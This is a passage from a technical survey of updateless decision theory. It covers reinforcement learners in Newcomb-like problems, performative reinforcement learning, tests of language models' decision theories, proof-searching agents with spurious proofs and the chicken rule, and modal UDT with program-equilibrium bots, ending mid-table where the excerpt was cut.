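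A more common method, policy gradient, can reach the opposite result. After each episode, it adjusts the probabilities of the actions the agent took according to the reward that followed. On tails, paying leads to a loss of $10, so paying becomes less likely. On heads the agent took no action, so the $100 gives the method nothing to reinforce. The calculation leaves out the reward that arrives through Omega's prediction:

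```
slope of average reward = effect of the action + effect of the prediction
                     45 = −5 + 50
```

Ordinary policy gradient includes only the −5, so the network learns to refuse. The designer can restore the missing 50 by recording the simulated answer as one of the agent's actions in the heads episode. Rewards from both branches then update the same parameters.

Training also fails to produce the updateless answer if the designer uses only tails episodes, or lets Omega consult a frozen older copy of the network, whose answers no longer depend on the current parameters. If the network can distinguish the simulation from reality, it will learn to pay in the simulation and refuse in reality.

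The frequencies of the training episodes serve as the prior. If more than 31% of the training encounters were with No-mega, who rewards refusers, even a trainer that compared whole policies would produce a network that refuses Omega. Such a network is updateless with respect to the episodes the designer chose to generate, and the method does not check whether those episodes resemble the world.

### Agents that learn the values of actions

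Many reinforcement learners estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens to these learners when rewards also depend directly on the policy. Its motivating example is self-driving cars. An experiment that secretly varied the cars' driving style from day to day might show that careful driving is best, but once other drivers know that the cars are careful, they may start cutting them off.

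In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. One-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5, so the agent estimates that two-boxing is better by 5 whatever its policy. But an agent that always one-boxes earns 10 per round, while one that always two-boxes earns 5.

Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this. If such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that it chooses only actions that are best given that the agent follows it. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this problem. In counterfactual mugging, the learner would estimate −$10 for paying on tails and $0 for refusing, so it would refuse. The theorem assumes that the agent keeps exploring. An agent that stops trying two-boxing early enough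 can keep one-boxing because it never discovers the extra 5.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will choose, and the only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't randomize evenly, so it keeps switching. In a variant where the best policy is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time, Bell and colleagues found that a learner whose choices became less random over time reliably reached that policy if the randomness declined slowly enough. The learners kept cycling between the three moves in a game of rock-paper-scissors with heavy penalties for losing, played against an opponent who copied the agent's probabilities.

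The paper left other kinds of learner to future work. It suggested learning the value of each policy instead of each action, which would in principle avoid the problem but might not be practical.

A larger body of work has since studied nearly the same problem under the name performative reinforcement learning. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced this setting, in which the agent's policy changes the environment it acts in. A policy is stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment that the first policy creates. It is optimal if it earns the most when each policy is evaluated in the environment it creates. In Bell and colleagues' problem, two-boxing is stable and one-boxing is optimal. Repeatedly retraining an agent on data from its last deployment is meant to find a stable policy, so it can lead to two-boxing. The optimal policy is the updateless one, because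 it maximises the expected reward from the start of the episode.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first algorithm proved to reach an optimal policy in polynomial time. The algorithm tries slightly altered policies, compares their total rewards and moves in the direction that raises the reward. The proof assumes that the environment changes smoothly with the policy, that every policy visits every state often enough, and that random behaviour earns a bonus that is large relative to the policy's effect on the environment. This last condition is awkward for problems with strong predictors. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a bonus with a weight of 5 would make it optimal to one-box only 73% of the time.

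*Performative Policy Gradient*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends the policy-gradient method to account for the policy's effect on the environment. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the smoothness assumption and lets the agent choose at random among several policies. Such a learner can always get as close as desired to local stability, meaning that no small change of policy would help if the environment stayed as it was. But in one of Mandal's examples, no mixture of policies is stable against larger changes. So far, convergence to the optimum has required assumptions about how the environment responds.

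### Learning which promises to trust

Reinforcement learners of these kinds don't address logical uncertainty. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposed a standard of rationality for agents that cannot work out every consequence of what they know. The agent faces an endless series of decisions, and for each one it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward.

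The standard requires that, in the long run, the agent's estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, the agent must also keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the predictions. A computer with limited resources can meet this standard.

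One of their examples is an offer that defeats an agent with perfect knowledge of its own choices. Option A pays ½. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose A would value B at 1 and switch to B, but if it knew it would choose B, it would value B at 0 and switch to A. An agent that meets the standard learns to choose A and expect ½, because A always pays the ½ promised by the hypothesis that recommends it, while B pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. The agent doesn't need to calculate what B would have paid, so the theory needs no logical counterfactuals.

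The same approach supports one-boxing in a repeated Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor. The hypothesis "take one box and expect $1,000,000" does well when the agent follows it, and "take both and expect $1,001,000" does not. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that two such agents playing a game against each other repeatedly can settle on any outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone, including either mutual cooperation or mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

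Counterfactual mugging is different, because the theory requires the agent to seek the highest reward in each decision separately. Suppose that tails rounds and heads rounds arrive as separate decisions and that the agent always pays on tails. Because it never refuses, it never tests a hypothesis that recommends refusing and predicts a reward of $0, so that hypothesis never fails. The agent must therefore eventually expect at least $0 on tails, even though it loses $10 each time. On heads it must expect $100, since a prediction of $100 is always correct. Its estimates would stay above its rewards on average, which the standard forbids, so the agent cannot keep paying every time.

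The result changes if each round starts before the toss and the agent can choose between "pay if tails" and "refuse if tails". The agent then learns that the first option is worth $45 on average, and takes it. So whoever divides the agent's experience into decisions determines whether it acts updatelessly. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, so they don't cover a choice the agent faces once.

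### Language models

Anyone can describe these problems to a language model in words. Asking it what a CDT agent would do, or what a policy earns on average, tests whether it understands the problem. To see which theory its answers agree with, one can ask what it would choose itself. Counterfactual mugging and the transparent Newcomb problem are good choices for this, since only the updateless theory recommends paying in the first and leaving the $1,000 in the second.

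A model might still give the updateless answer because it has read that answer, which has been discussed online since at least 2009. Changing the numbers helps check this. If Omega asks for $10 on tails but offers only $8 on heads, the policy of paying loses $1 on average, and an updateless agent refuses. It should also refuse the original offer if it had a 40% prior chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A model that has only memorised "pay Omega" will wrongly pay in both cases.

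A model that answers every variant correctly has done in words what the ten-line UDT1.1 program does in code, with the question in place of the `world` function. The model may have compared the policies to write its reply, but it doesn't necessarily choose its own actions that way. For example, it might not pay if it controlled a bank account and was told that the coin had landed tails.

How the model would act depends partly on how its developers trained it. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studied agents that maximise a score from an overseer. What such an agent does can depend on both the decision theory it uses to choose and the one the overseer uses to judge its choices. Suppose the developers reward the model according to how highly human raters score its answers. If raters prefer the answer "I would pay", the model can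 learn to write it even if no heads episode in training ever rewarded it for being predicted to pay. The reward itself would favour paying only if the developers ran both branches and let the rewards from each change the parameters that produce the answer on tails.

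## Agents that choose by searching for proofs

Dai wanted the agent to work out from its world's code what depends on its answer, but he left that job to the unwritten subroutine M. In 2010 Vladimir Nesov, who had devised counterfactual mugging, and Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, replaced M with a search for formal proofs. This gave the agent a complete algorithm, but one that could fail in a strange way.

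### A world with no parameters

Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) uses Slepnev's model of Newcomb's problem. Here `agent()` returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both:

```python
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The program takes no arguments, so its code alone determines its output. A programmer could paste the agent's code into both places where `agent()` appears and get one fixed program with no visible boundary between agent and world. Nesov asks how an agent can control the output of such a program.

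Nesov also argues against bringing back a parameter. Suppose a programmer writes the world as `world(action)`, where `action` is what the agent does, but the prediction comes from `agent2()`, a differently written program that always returns the same answer as the agent. An agent that looked only at the parameter would treat the prediction as fixed and take both boxes. Nesov concludes that the agent should work out from the code how the outcome depends on its action.

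Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes an algorithm that does this:

```
agent():
    for each proof up to a fixed maximum length:
        if it proves "agent() == a implies world() == u":
            record the pair (a, u)
    return the a from the pair with the highest u
```

The agent searches for proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms are strong enough to describe how any computer program runs. A formal proof is a string of symbols that a computer can check, so the agent can check every string up to the maximum length and keep the valid proofs.

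In Newcomb's problem, the search soon turns up two useful proofs:

- Assume `agent() == 1`. Then `box2` is 1,000,000 and the last line adds nothing to it, so `world() == 1000000`.
- Assume `agent() == 2`. Then `box2` is 0 and the last line adds 1,000, so `world() == 1000`.

The agent returns 1, and `world()` returns 1,000,000. Neither proof depends on how the agent's code works. If the predictor runs `agent2()` instead, the agent also needs a proof that `agent2()` and `agent()` return the same number. That proof is longer, but a search with a high enough limit will find it. A person makes the same kind of judgement when they recognize that two calculators of different design give the same answer, but here no programmer has to supply it.

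A UDT1.1 agent that ran `world` to compare its policies would call itself forever. The proof-searching agent avoids the loop because it reasons about the code of `world` without running it.

Slepnev's agent receives no observations, but its output can be a whole policy. For counterfactual mugging, the programmer writes `world()` to return the average payoff over the two results of the coin toss. The agent can then prove that `world()` returns 45 if its policy is to pay on tails and 0 if its policy is to refuse, so it pays. The other test problems work the same way if the programmer writes the probabilities into the world program, so the prior still comes from the programmer.

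### Why the false premises do no harm at first

In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Because the agent in Newcomb's problem returns 1, the statement "`agent() == 2` implies `world() == u`" is true for every u, including a billion. The agent nevertheless assigned two-boxing a payoff of only $1,000.

Slepnev explains this with a proof by contradiction. Suppose the search found proofs of two different payoffs for taking both boxes, $1,000 and $5,000. The payoff can't be both amounts, so together these proofs imply that the agent does not take both boxes. Anything follows from a false premise, so a few more lines prove that taking both boxes yields a billion dollars. The agent would find that proof too and take both boxes, so PA would have proved a false statement. Since PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the agent never finds a second payoff for either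 action. The argument requires the limit on proof length to leave room for the extra lines.

This agent always halts, and Slepnev said it could be written in any ordinary programming language, though in the comments he called it completely impractical. With an alphabet of 20 symbols there are about 10^130 strings of 100 symbols, and a formal proof about even a small program is likely to need more than 100 symbols.

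The length limit is also awkward because, if it is too low, the agent misses the genuine proofs or the extra lines that protect it from misleading ones. Slepnev later called the limit a magic constant that nobody can derive from the world program alone. A designer might prefer to drop the limit and let the agent stop as soon as it has one proof about each action.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent of this kind can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and the world program pays it the value of the note. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how it can end up with the $5. He assumes that the agent knows the order in which it searches, and that it would reach any proof of "taking the 10 yields 0" before any proof that the 10 yields something else. PA can then prove each step of the following argument:

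1. If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5. This follows from the code of the world, and the agent finds the proof.
2. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the 5.
3. Then there is a proof that the agent does not take the 10.
4. Then there is a proof that taking the 10 yields 0, because a false premise implies anything.
5. The agent finds that proof before any other proof about the 10.
6. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.

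So if there is a proof that the agent takes the 5, the agent takes the 5. That seems harmless, because nothing so far shows that the proof assumed in step 2 exists.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, supplies it. If PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some sentence S, then PA proves S. So although everything PA proves is true, PA proves such a statement only for sentences that it can prove anyway. For example, PA does not prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because it would then have to prove that 0 = 1.

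Here the sentence is "the agent takes the $5". The six steps prove that if this sentence is provable, it is true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves it. The supposition in step 2 is therefore correct, the remaining steps follow, and the agent takes the $5.

The proof that taking the $10 yields $0 is called spurious. It contains no mistake, and its conclusion is true, but only because the agent acts on it and leaves the $10. If the agent had taken the $10, it would have received $10. The agent goes wrong by treating a logical implication as a prediction of what would happen if it acted differently.

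This result depends on the order in which the agent searches through proofs. Benson-Tilsen points out that without the assumption about order, the agent could use the same argument to prove that it takes the 10, and PA would contradict itself. In a world this small, an agent that listed proofs from shortest to longest would probably reach the genuine proof about the 10 first.

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows how a spurious proof can lead an agent to make the worse choice. The agent checks proofs from a supplier, a program that looks for a proof of the statement "taking the 5 yields 5, and not taking it yields at most 5". If the supplier finds one, the agent confirms that it is valid and takes the 5. Both halves of the statement are then true, the second because its premise is false. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem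 it is provable. The supplier therefore finds the proof, and the agent gets $5 less than it could have.

The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before paying out the $10. A genuine proof must trace the calculation, which makes it much longer, but the spurious proof can ignore it. An agent designed to look first at actions with short proofs might then take the $5.

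Dai's M would also be at risk of spurious reasoning. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. M assigns 99% probability to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and 99% to "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent therefore takes action 2 and receives 5. Both implications are then true, so testing M only for accuracy would not reveal the problem.

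### The chicken rule

In 2011, Nesov suggested that the agent should first look for proofs that it will not take some action. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that action. This became known as playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule.

The rule breaks step 6 of the argument in the five-and-ten problem. If there were a proof that the agent takes the 5, there would also be a proof that it does not take the 10, and the rule would make it take the 10. A proof that the agent takes the 5 would therefore no longer lead it to take the 5, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

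Slepnev built the rule into an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. The agent uses it to find out whether PA proves a sentence, by asking about a program that searches for a proof and stops when it finds one. The agent works as follows:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
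2. For each action, find a utility u such that PA proves "taking this action yields u". If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

The agent never acts on step 1, because doing so would make one of PA's theorems false, and PA is sound. If PA proved two different payoffs for the same action, it would also prove that the agent does not take that action, so each action has at most one provable payoff. The agent therefore takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem and one box in Newcomb's problem. More generally, whenever PA proves what each action yields, the agent takes the action with the highest payoff.

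This guarantee doesn't depend on a length limit or a search order, but the agent is no longer computable because it needs a halting oracle, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can implement. A later design, modal UDT, restricts the agent to worlds that a simpler logic can describe, where a computer can always determine whether a proof exists.

Benson-Tilsen investigated whether choosing the search order carefully could replace the chicken rule. His agent also has an oracle. For each action, it asks about the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves. He shows that it always records either the true payoff or the payoff it asked about first. If it begins with 5 for the $5 note and 0 for the $10 note, it takes the $5. If it begins with the highest possible payoff for every action, it always makes the best choice. If PA had ruled out an action, the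 agent would credit that action with the highest payoff and then take an action credited in this way, contradicting a theorem of PA. Starting with the highest payoff therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best choice for all payoffs.

He was not fully satisfied with this conclusion. The agent seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself, and it is unclear whether an agent that can edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities, for which occasional exploration serves a similar purpose.

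### Repairs without an oracle

Two finite versions of the rule appeared in March 2012. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov (2012) starts from a problem for which the programmer knows the length L of the genuine proofs. If the agent also found a spurious proof no longer than L, it could combine it with the genuine one into a proof, only slightly longer than 2L, that it does not take the action in question. The agent therefore applies the chicken rule to all proofs up to this combined length before it chooses.

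With the right bound, this program makes the same choice as the oracle agent and always halts. But someone has to know the right L, which in practice means having already found the proofs that the agent is supposed to find. A commenter added that raising the bound changes the agent's code, which could lengthen the proofs about it. Nesov agreed that this was possible and said the programmer would need a value of L that is still large enough after the change.

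Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* lets the agent set its own limit on proof length. The agent searches until it has found, for every action, a proof that taking the action implies a particular utility. It calls the length of the longest of these proofs L. It then searches for a proof shorter than 10^L that it does not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest utility found in the first search.

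Suppose this agent found a spurious proof that the $10 note yields 0. The proof has to include a statement about the world program, so L is probably larger than the length of that program's code. The genuine proof that the note yields 10, and the contradiction between the two proofs, would then easily fit within 10^L. The agent would conclude that it does not take the $10, and so would take it, which is impossible if PA is sound. The agent therefore never finds the spurious proof first.

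This program needs no oracle and no constant chosen for the particular problem. It halts if PA has at least one proof about each action, and otherwise its first search never ends. It can still fail if the genuine proofs are exponentially longer than the spurious ones. Its success can also depend on how the world program is written, since another version that returns the same value may have much longer proofs. It is even less practical than the 2010 agent, because if L is 100, the second search covers proofs of up to 10^100 symbols, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

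Both repairs rely on the genuine proof being reasonably short. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against using proof length to identify which consequences are genuine. In its example, action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. PA is consistent, so action 1 is intuitively worth 10.

Suppose an agent chooses action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 yields 10. PA then has a short proof that action 1 yields 0. If the agent takes action 1, PA must have proved that action 1 yields 10. By retracing the agent's successful search, PA can also prove that the agent takes action 1. PA therefore proves that the agent receives 10, and hence that PA is consistent. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if the agent takes action 1, PA is inconsistent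 and the payoff is 0. PA has no proof that action 1 yields 10.

### Proof-based UDT and retro-blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein give a particularly simple version of the agent, which they call proof-based UDT. It requires a finite list of policies and a finite list of outcomes, sorted from best to worst:

```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each policy:
        if PA proves "agent() == policy implies world() == outcome":
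            return policy
return the first policy on the list
```

The algorithm needs no separate chicken rule when it analyses itself, because its search starts with the best outcome. If PA proved that the agent does not adopt some policy, it would also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome. The algorithm would then either return that policy, contradicting PA, or return another policy that actually leads to the best outcome.

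Their main example, which they call retro-blackmail, is the blackmail that a CDT agent fails to protect itself against. A researcher has a copy of the agent's original code and a virus that would cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each. The agent can stop the virus by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher is cautious and deploys the virus only after concluding from the code that the agent will pay. In millions of dollars, the agent gets 0 if the virus is not deployed, −100 if it pays and −150 if it refuses and the virus runs.

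Proof-based UDT starts with the outcome 0 and tries the policy of paying. If the agent pays, the copy that the researcher studies also pays, so the researcher deploys the virus. There is no proof that paying leads to 0, so the agent next tries refusing. If the agent refuses, so does the copy, and the researcher does nothing. PA proves that refusing leads to 0, so the agent refuses.

A CDT agent might even pay to avoid being made like this. If it is certain that the copy would give in, it expects that changing its own code to make it refuse would increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. It would therefore spend as much as $49 million to prevent the change.

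Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, also run the algorithm on a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of the agent, with outcomes 3, 2, 1 and 0. Neither cooperating nor defecting provably leads to 3, because the copy makes the same choice as the agent. Cooperating provably leads to 2, so the agent cooperates.

The algorithm needs a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they are trying to define the best choice, and they leave practical programs for later. They are more concerned that the algorithm can recognise a good policy only if PA proves that the policy leads to a particular outcome. That is a problem in worlds with chance events, and in worlds where other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do. When the probabilities are known, a programmer can make the world program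 return an average, as in counterfactual mugging. An agent with uncertain beliefs would need to calculate its expected utility given that it adopts a policy, and if it is certain that it won't adopt that policy, the calculation again involves dividing by zero.

Another objection to proof-based UDT is that it doesn't define what would follow from an action that an agent does not take. Consider a program that always outputs "Low", in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". When asked for this program's best option, proof-based UDT can return "Medium". Peano arithmetic proves that the program does not output "Medium", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Medium", it gets 3. If the algorithm tries "Medium" before "High", it finds this proof and returns "Medium".

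It is hard to say what the right answer would mean, because the program cannot output "High". Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent too. A proof-searching agent makes good choices when it analyses itself because it cannot prove in advance which option it will reject. Someone who already knows the agent's choice cannot rely on this ignorance. Slepnev had already warned that an agent using his method to reason about a different agent would "fail miserably".

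Yet people seem able to reason about impossible suppositions. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. Soares and Fallenstein observe that we can imagine how internet encryption would collapse if that were false, and that the story would still make sense after someone had proved it true. They found no formal method for judging such stories that an agent could use. Schwarz similarly complains that FDT relies on the same kind of supposition without explaining how to calculate the probabilities of its outcomes. He also doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares needed to use a mathematical falsehood.

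### When the agent can predict its predictor

Being able to prove more can leave the agent worse off. In a game that Slepnev described in 2011, a person and a proof-based UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so they write 9. The agent simulates the person, proves that any number above 1 would yield nothing, and writes 1.

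Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem with the same difficulty. The predictor has modest computing power but understands in general terms how the agent reasons. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. Once it has worked out her prediction, it knows what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only that one. The predictor can foresee this without simulating the agent in detail, so she leaves the opaque box empty. The agent receives $1,000, while an agent she could rely on to take only the opaque box would receive $1,000,000.

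*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives two formal versions in which the result depends on whether the agent or the predictor has the stronger axioms. They use PA along with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. In both, the agent looks for proofs of the highest payoff first, as in proof-based UDT.

In the version where the agent fails, it searches all proofs in PA, and the predictor searches proofs in ZFC up to some length. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove its outcome by tracing each step. If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, so the agent takes both. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing, so the agent still takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so the predictor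 finds that proof and leaves the box empty.

The other version swaps the two systems. The agent searches proofs in ZFC up to some length, while the predictor searches all proofs in PA and fills the box if she finds one that the agent one-boxes. Because ZFC proves that PA is sound, the agent can quickly prove that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does, which is when the box is full. So it proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, finds no proof of a higher payoff and takes one box. The agent's search is finite, so PA can prove its outcome, and the predictor finds that proof and fills the box. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* obtains the same two results for agents with oracles.

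The agent succeeds if it can prove how the prediction depends on its choice before it proves what the prediction is. If it proves the prediction first, it treats the prediction as a fixed fact and fails. Proof-based UDT ignores its observations when it picks a policy, but it uses everything it can calculate, so simulating the predictor affects it much as looking into the box would affect an updateful agent. This is an example of the problem that Demski and Garrabrant call logical updatelessness.

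One commenter suggested that two-boxing might be right in the failing version, because PA does not prove the predictor's axioms consistent, so the agent has no grounds for trusting her. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing yields $0 without also proving that it yields $1,000,000.

Nesov sketched a fix that applies the chicken rule to the predictor. Suppose she predicts one-boxing only if she has proved it. The agent's rule is to take both boxes if it discovers such a prediction within its first M steps of reasoning. That discovery would make the conclusion of her proof false, so the agent cannot make it that early. The agent might still prove that she will predict one-boxing if it takes one box, and act on that proof before it has simulated her. Nesov left it as an open problem to prove that the agent would then one-box and that the predictor would expect it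 to. Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat as opponents in this way, and Nesov replied that he had not proposed a complete decision algorithm.

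## Modal UDT, a version that runs on a computer

The most reliable proof-searching agents need either a halting oracle or a search that no computer could finish. For some problems, a computer without an oracle can still work out what an agent with one would do. This requires a programmer to write every relevant fact about the agent and its world as a statement about what is provable. Slepnev, who had designed the oracle agent, proposed restating the agent in this form, and the result became known as modal UDT.

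### Working out what is provable

Provability logic adds one symbol, a box, to the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". □S means "Peano arithmetic (PA) proves S". If ⊥ stands for a contradiction, □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. Logicians have studied this logic since the early 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, and call its standard version GL, after Gödel and Löb. Arbital's *Modal combat* notes that a computer can always decide whether a formula is a theorem of GL, but that GL cannot express "for every number" or "for every program".

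For formulas without variables, the procedure is short and uses a row of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. □S is true at a world if S is true at every lower-numbered world, and everything else works as usual within each world. There are no worlds below world 0, so every boxed statement is true there, even □⊥. At world 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at world 0, but □□⊥ is still true.

World 0 therefore represents a situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. In world 1, PA is consistent, but adding the axiom that PA is consistent would make the system inconsistent. In reality, PA is consistent, PA with that axiom is also consistent, and so on without end. A formula's real truth value is the one it settles on as the world number grows.

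Every formula eventually settles, because a boxed statement can change from true to false as we move up the row, but never back. If none changes between one world and the next, none will change later. A problem with six boxed statements therefore settles by world 6 at the latest.

An agent that reasons about itself leads to formulas that refer to themselves. Some of these have no solution, such as "A is true if and only if A is false", and others have more than one, such as "A is true if and only if A is true". Neither problem arises if A appears only inside boxes on the right-hand side. The value of A at each world then depends only on lower worlds, so a computer can fill in the values from the bottom up. The fixed-point theorem of GL guarantees that a formula restricted in this way has a solution, and a companion theorem guarantees that all its solutions are provably equivalent.

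### Programs that read each other's code

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applies this method to a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier researchers had proposed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate with each other, but adding a single comment to one copy's code makes both defect.

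Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as PA is sound. It is less obvious what two FairBots do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Let A mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and B mean "the second FairBot cooperates":

```
A if and only if □B
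B if and only if □A
```

At world 0 both boxed statements are true, so both programs cooperate. At world 1, the boxed statements are true again because both programs cooperated at every lower world. The same happens at every higher world, so the real answer is mutual cooperation. Slepnev had proved this earlier using Löb's theorem. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms.

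A rule that sounds more generous does worse. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. When two of these programs meet, each can prove at world 0 that the other defects, because everything is provable there. Both therefore defect at world 0, which makes "the other defects" provable at world 1, and the same step repeats at every later world.

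FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates and which it could safely exploit. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus, since nobody feels obliged to help a virus spread because it made them only mildly ill. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. The table shows what the first program in each match does.

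| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperate | defect | defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | defect |

The added axiom lets PrudentBot exclude world 0. Without it, PrudentBot could not prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0.

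No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

### The algorithm on the five-and-ten problem

Modal UDT represents both the agent and its world as modal formulas. The programmer lists the possible actions and outcomes, and writes a formula for when each outcome occurs. As in Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based UDT, the agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst, searching for a proof that some action implies the outcome, and takes a default action if it finds none. The formula □(action → outcome) states that such a proof exists, so the agent's choice can be written as a formula too.

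To make the five-and-ten problem as hard as possible for the agent, suppose the programmer lists the $5 note first and makes it the default. The possible outcomes are $10, $5 and $0.

| Statement | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| □(takes the $5 → gets $10) | true | false | false |
| □(takes the $10 → gets $10) | true | true | true |
| □(takes the $10 → gets $0) | true | true | false |
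| The agent takes | $5 | $10 | $10 |

At world 0 everything is provable, so the search stops at its first test, "taking the $5 leads to $10", and the agent takes the $5. The same test fails at world 1 because at world 0 the agent took the $5 and got only $5. The next test, "taking the $10 leads to $10", succeeds at every world, so from world 1 on the agent takes the $10. The spurious statement that taking the $10 leads to $0 is still provable at world 1, since the agent didn't take the $10 at world 0. This doesn't affect the agent's choice, because the search tests better outcomes first.

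A few lines of Python can carry out this calculation:

```python
def modal_udt(world, actions, outcomes, default, height=50):
    below = []                      # (action, outcome) at each lower world
    for n in range(height):
        provable = lambda a, u: all(u2 == u for a2, u2 in below if a2 == a)
        choice = next((a for u in outcomes for a in actions
                       if provable(a, u)), default)
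        below.append((choice, world(choice, below)))
    return below[-1]

modal_udt(lambda choice, below: choice, [5, 10], [10, 5, 0], default=5)
```

The last line returns `(10, 10)`, so the agent takes the $10 and gets $10. The `world` function also receives the record of lower worlds, so a predictor inside it can check what is provable. The program takes one box if `world` describes Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent. For counterfactual mugging, the actions are policies and the outcomes are their average payoffs, $45 for paying and $0 for refusing, and the program pays.

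The short UDT1.1 program ran its `world` function on every policy. This program runs `world` only on the action the agent takes at each level, so it judges an action only by the levels at which the agent takes it.

### What happened when the researchers ran it

Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a Haskell program that evaluates matches between programs like FairBot, and they used it to check the results in the 2014 paper. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later extended it to modal UDT. The user supplies a default action, a world made of modal formulas, and a number that sets how strong a consistency axiom the agent adds to PA. The program works out what modal UDT does.

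The researchers tried modal UDT on a version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega fills the opaque box if and only if PA proves that the agent will take only that box, rather than simulating the agent. In the program's output, modal UDT takes whatever action the programmer made the default. The researchers thought they had proved a different result on a whiteboard, but they found a mistake when they rechecked the proof.

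The calculation is short enough to follow by hand. Here the programmer lists one-boxing before two-boxing.

| World | The agent takes | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one box | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | both | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | both | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | one box | empty | $0 |
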